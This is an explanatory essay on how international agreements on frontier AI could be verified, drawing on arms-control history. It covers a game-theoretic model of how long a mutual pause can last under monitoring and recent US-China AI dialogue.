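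In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights.

A company can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its image-reading Llama models from EU-based developers and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model protects Europeans from faults in a product they would have used, but not from a hacker elsewhere who uses the model to attack them.

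A company that stays in the market but withholds evidence risks a fine, though it may have a real excuse if its own government forbids disclosure. Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from examining the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. It would have no effect on a military laboratory, because a laboratory of that kind doesn't sell shares.

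Accepting another country's audits would save companies from repeating the same work, but regulators have to trust each other's inspectors first. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019. The AI Act allows similar recognition of foreign bodies that assess "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but it has no such provision for the duties on frontier models. A developer could send the European Commission the audit that Illinois will require from 2028, and the Commission would decide how much weight to give it.

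That seems right for now, because an audit against a company's own safety framework would not show that the company had reduced its risks enough to satisfy the AI Act. Regulators could more easily start by accepting each other's raw test results, provided each result came with the exact configuration of the system tested.

### What an inspection gives away

*Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains that verifiers need special tools because inspectors standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. These tools worry the inspected state because a device that can confirm that a cluster is not training a forbidden model may be similar to one that can copy a permitted model or reveal what an army uses it for. The state has to decide whether the agreement's benefits justify the risk that someone will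 misuse what the tools reveal.

A state may also distrust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Proving that a chip contains no hidden function is very difficult, so a treaty that relied on American chips to monitor China would need much stronger evidence than the manufacturer's assurance.

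Features that let an outsider switch off a chip raise a bigger objection. Ansari notes that they would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing. By contrast, the IAEA's nuclear inspectors cannot remotely shut down a member's reactor. Some engineers have proposed chips that would carry out certain training runs only with approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

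Governments could also abuse monitoring at home. A register of who owns AI chips and what they run on them would help treaty inspectors, but it would also help an authoritarian government find dissidents who have their own computers, or help an established company lobby against smaller rivals. Cryptography can limit what each inspector sees, though Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

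### Lessons from missiles, reactors and germs

The **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty** of 1987 shows that rivals can accept highly intrusive inspection if it is limited to a narrow question. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. At Votkinsk in Russia, the Americans had to check that canisters leaving the plant did not contain banned SS-20 missiles, which resembled the permitted SS-25. An X-ray machine scanned only part of each canister, enough to distinguish the two missiles without revealing the whole design. Even so, in 1990 the Soviet side moved several missiles out without a scan during a dispute over how the machine should work.

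An AI treaty could also limit verification to a narrow question, for example by having a jointly guarded computer output only "pass" or "fail". But compliance would be harder to verify than under the INF Treaty, which banned whole classes of missile, so finding a single one would have proved a violation. A forbidden training run can use the same chips in the same building as a permitted one. Each side could also watch the other cut up its missiles, but nobody can be sure that a deleted model has no copies.

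Before 1991, the IAEA missed secret nuclear work in Iraq, some of it inside a complex that inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on much more of its nuclear industry and gives inspectors wider access, sometimes at two hours' notice. An AI treaty would similarly need to give inspectors the right to look for undeclared computing power. However, the Additional Protocol applies only to states that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

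The comparison with nuclear agreements is weaker on technical grounds, because a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other chip. Nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can pick up on a cloth years later, and border guards can detect radioactive material.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole type of weapon but has no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The programme's first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not leave until 1989, which is strong evidence against assuming that someone in a large secret project will soon expose it. In 2001 the United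 States rejected a draft verification protocol, partly because inspections might expose defence and commercial secrets.

Large AI training runs are easier to monitor than germ laboratories because they still need far more equipment, though this advantage will shrink as training needs fewer chips. But an AI agreement is harder to keep. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969 and lost little militarily by keeping its promise, while a country that stopped developing AI as its rival continued could lose much more.

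### When a state is caught

An agreement also needs a response to cheating, and arms control has a poor record of responding to it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year and, after a negotiated freeze that lasted until 2002, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014. Russia denied it, and the United States found no remedy except to leave the treaty in 2019.

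Breakout time is the period between a detectable breach and a decisive advantage. The American government said that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran raised the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. For a pause in AI development, the compliant country has to notice the cheating and restart its own programme before the cheat catches up:

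*detection time + restart time < catch-up time*

Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a violation. How quickly the compliant country can respond depends on whether it kept its chips, staff and models ready, but keeping them ready may make its rival nervous.

### A model of how long a pause can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how breakout time changes during a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, while their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months.

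If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading to it, and that source runs out as the gap closes. A follower that waits a year before it starts cheating has four times as much computing power and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months, so the leader has less than half as long to respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

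Gan then asks whether each country would rather cheat. The answer depends on four payoffs. Each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4, and the two split control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country therefore gets:

- **2.5 if both pause:** 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2
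- **3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond:** 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8
- **1.0 if both race:** 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8
- **0.6 if it waits while the other advances:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both held back.

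Monitoring changes the calculation because a cheat who is caught in time gets only the 1.0 of a race. If monitoring exposes cheats at an average rate of *m* a month and the other country has *w* months in which to respond, the cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

*2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))*

which means that e^(−mw) can be at most 1.5/2.2, or about 68%, and *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. A shorter response window therefore requires more monitoring.

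Each country will accept a loss of at most 1.5 from monitoring, the difference in payoff between pausing together and racing. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a minimum window of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this minimum 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed (per month) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
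|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After two years, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would do better in a race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

Gan examines two ways to extend the agreement. In the first, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and each side verifies the other's work. In a separate simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. The same cut lowers the risk in the game from 10% to 6.8%, which makes pausing more attractive, so cooperation can last until month 25.5.

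The second is to halve the cost of monitoring, which extends cooperation to month 31.8. The game stops applying at that point, but cooperation does not break down. Only 4.2 months of the planned pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a party that started cheating then could catch up.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The model's most convincing result is that the window shrinks, because this follows from growing computing power and holds for a wide range of inputs. The dates are much less reliable, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost rather than estimating them.

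| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to pass top human experts at full speed | 19.1 |
| The leader can also break out faster as its computing power grows | 12.4 |
| Restarting takes two months instead of happening at once | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
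| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

Whether cooperation holds also depends heavily on the risks of catastrophe. The simulation that supplied the safety figure gives a 2.3% risk for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With those figures in Gan's game, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous. In a milder scenario, with a 28% risk from racing, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

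Another assumption is that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking a leader that has stopped. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first. The game therefore fits a world where even a temporary lead is useful, perhaps for a cyberattack. If only the final level matters, this follower has much less reason to cheat.

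The model also sets a low bar for deterrence, requiring only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A country that cheated anyway would therefore succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to cut that success rate to 10% would need a monitoring rate of about 0.19 a month from the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. The model includes the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out false alarms and the loss of secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom Gan cites, argue that such losses are why arms control is rare. Including these losses in the model would make cooperation end sooner.

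However, the countries in the model make one set of decisions at a time, and real governments that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to be honest. The time limit also exists only because computing power keeps growing, so governments could address its cause with a treaty that froze chip production. This matters for longer plans, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040, which would last more than three times as long as Gan's baseline allows.

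### Restricting research

A freeze on chips would not stop people from finding better training methods, which would let a secret project need fewer chips. Some researchers therefore want an agreement to restrict AI research itself.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on such research. Checking is difficult because useful experiments can require very few chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers made about half of the technical advances used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost less than $250,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

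Two facts help inspectors. Researchers eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people could contribute much to the research, which makes interviews and whistleblower schemes practical. For declared laboratories, Scher suggests that AI systems could screen code for forbidden work and report only violations. Inspectors could also examine the methods used in every training run on monitored chips, so a secret laboratory that discovered a better method might be unable to use it on the world's largest clusters.

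Scher guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would reduce research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If methods had been improving threefold a year and progress were proportional to effort, a tenfold gain that used to take two years would take about 21 at the 10% level. This estimate is very rough, because the researchers who continued might be the best ones and might have government support.

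The advantage of having few experts disappears once AI can do the research. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, and Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem. Finding one might require a challenge inspection like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but no member has ever requested one.

Scher leaves open which research a treaty should ban, and deciding this may be harder than verifying the ban. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots commercially successful. A pause that allowed safety research, as Gan's does, would need someone to decide every week which research qualifies. Reviewing papers before publication and monitoring researchers' computers would also give governments powers that Scher warns they could use for political repression or to suppress legitimate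 science. Only a very serious danger could therefore justify such restrictions, and even then it makes sense to start with whistleblower protection, which is cheap and hard to abuse.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have agreed to hold a dialogue on it. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement after Donald Trump's visit in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments went slightly further when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, promising to exchange views on "risks and benefits" by November and to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super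 intelligence".

Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that it is unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, but China's public summary did not mention such checks.

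Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither government published details of the guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

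Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The second would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small operation, while the first would not. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

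It would also be extremely hard to verify. Whether a person approved a strike depends on software and procedures inside a weapon system, which no army will open to a rival. For this reason, Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. In the same week as the summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Export controls may slow China down, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry, which would make chips harder to track from the factory.

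### Whether to start with a partial agreement

Supporters of small first steps can point to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, agreed to limit long-range missile launchers in 1972, and accepted inspectors at missile plants only in 1987. Ansari recommends a similar progression for AI, from domestic rules to agreements between two countries to a wider treaty. Working groups also give officials a contact on the other side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

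The argument against an agreement nobody can check is that it restrains only the countries that intend to comply. In Gan's game, a country that pauses without monitoring gets the worst of the four payoffs if its rival cheats. A vague agreement may even increase the danger by persuading voters and legislators that somebody has dealt with it.

The Cold War evidence is mixed. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. Each could count the other's launchers from satellites, and the agreement forbade interference with those satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from the same year, but neither country could count the other's germs, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

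Whether an agreement needs verification depends mostly on how much an honest country loses if the other one cheats. An incident channel is worth having without verification, because a country that reports an accident loses little if its rival keeps quiet about its own. An unverified limit on training is a bad deal, since the honest country could fall behind without knowing it. The understanding on military AI falls in between. Each country has its own reasons not to let software start a war, but those reasons may weaken if commanders come to believe that they will lose a war by waiting for a human decision.

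Early on, the dialogue could therefore be most useful for small exchanges that test whether the two sides can verify each other's claims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Each government could also declare the number of chips in one civilian data centre and let the other try to confirm it. A failure would do little harm, and engineers would learn which checks work before either country had to rely on them for its security.
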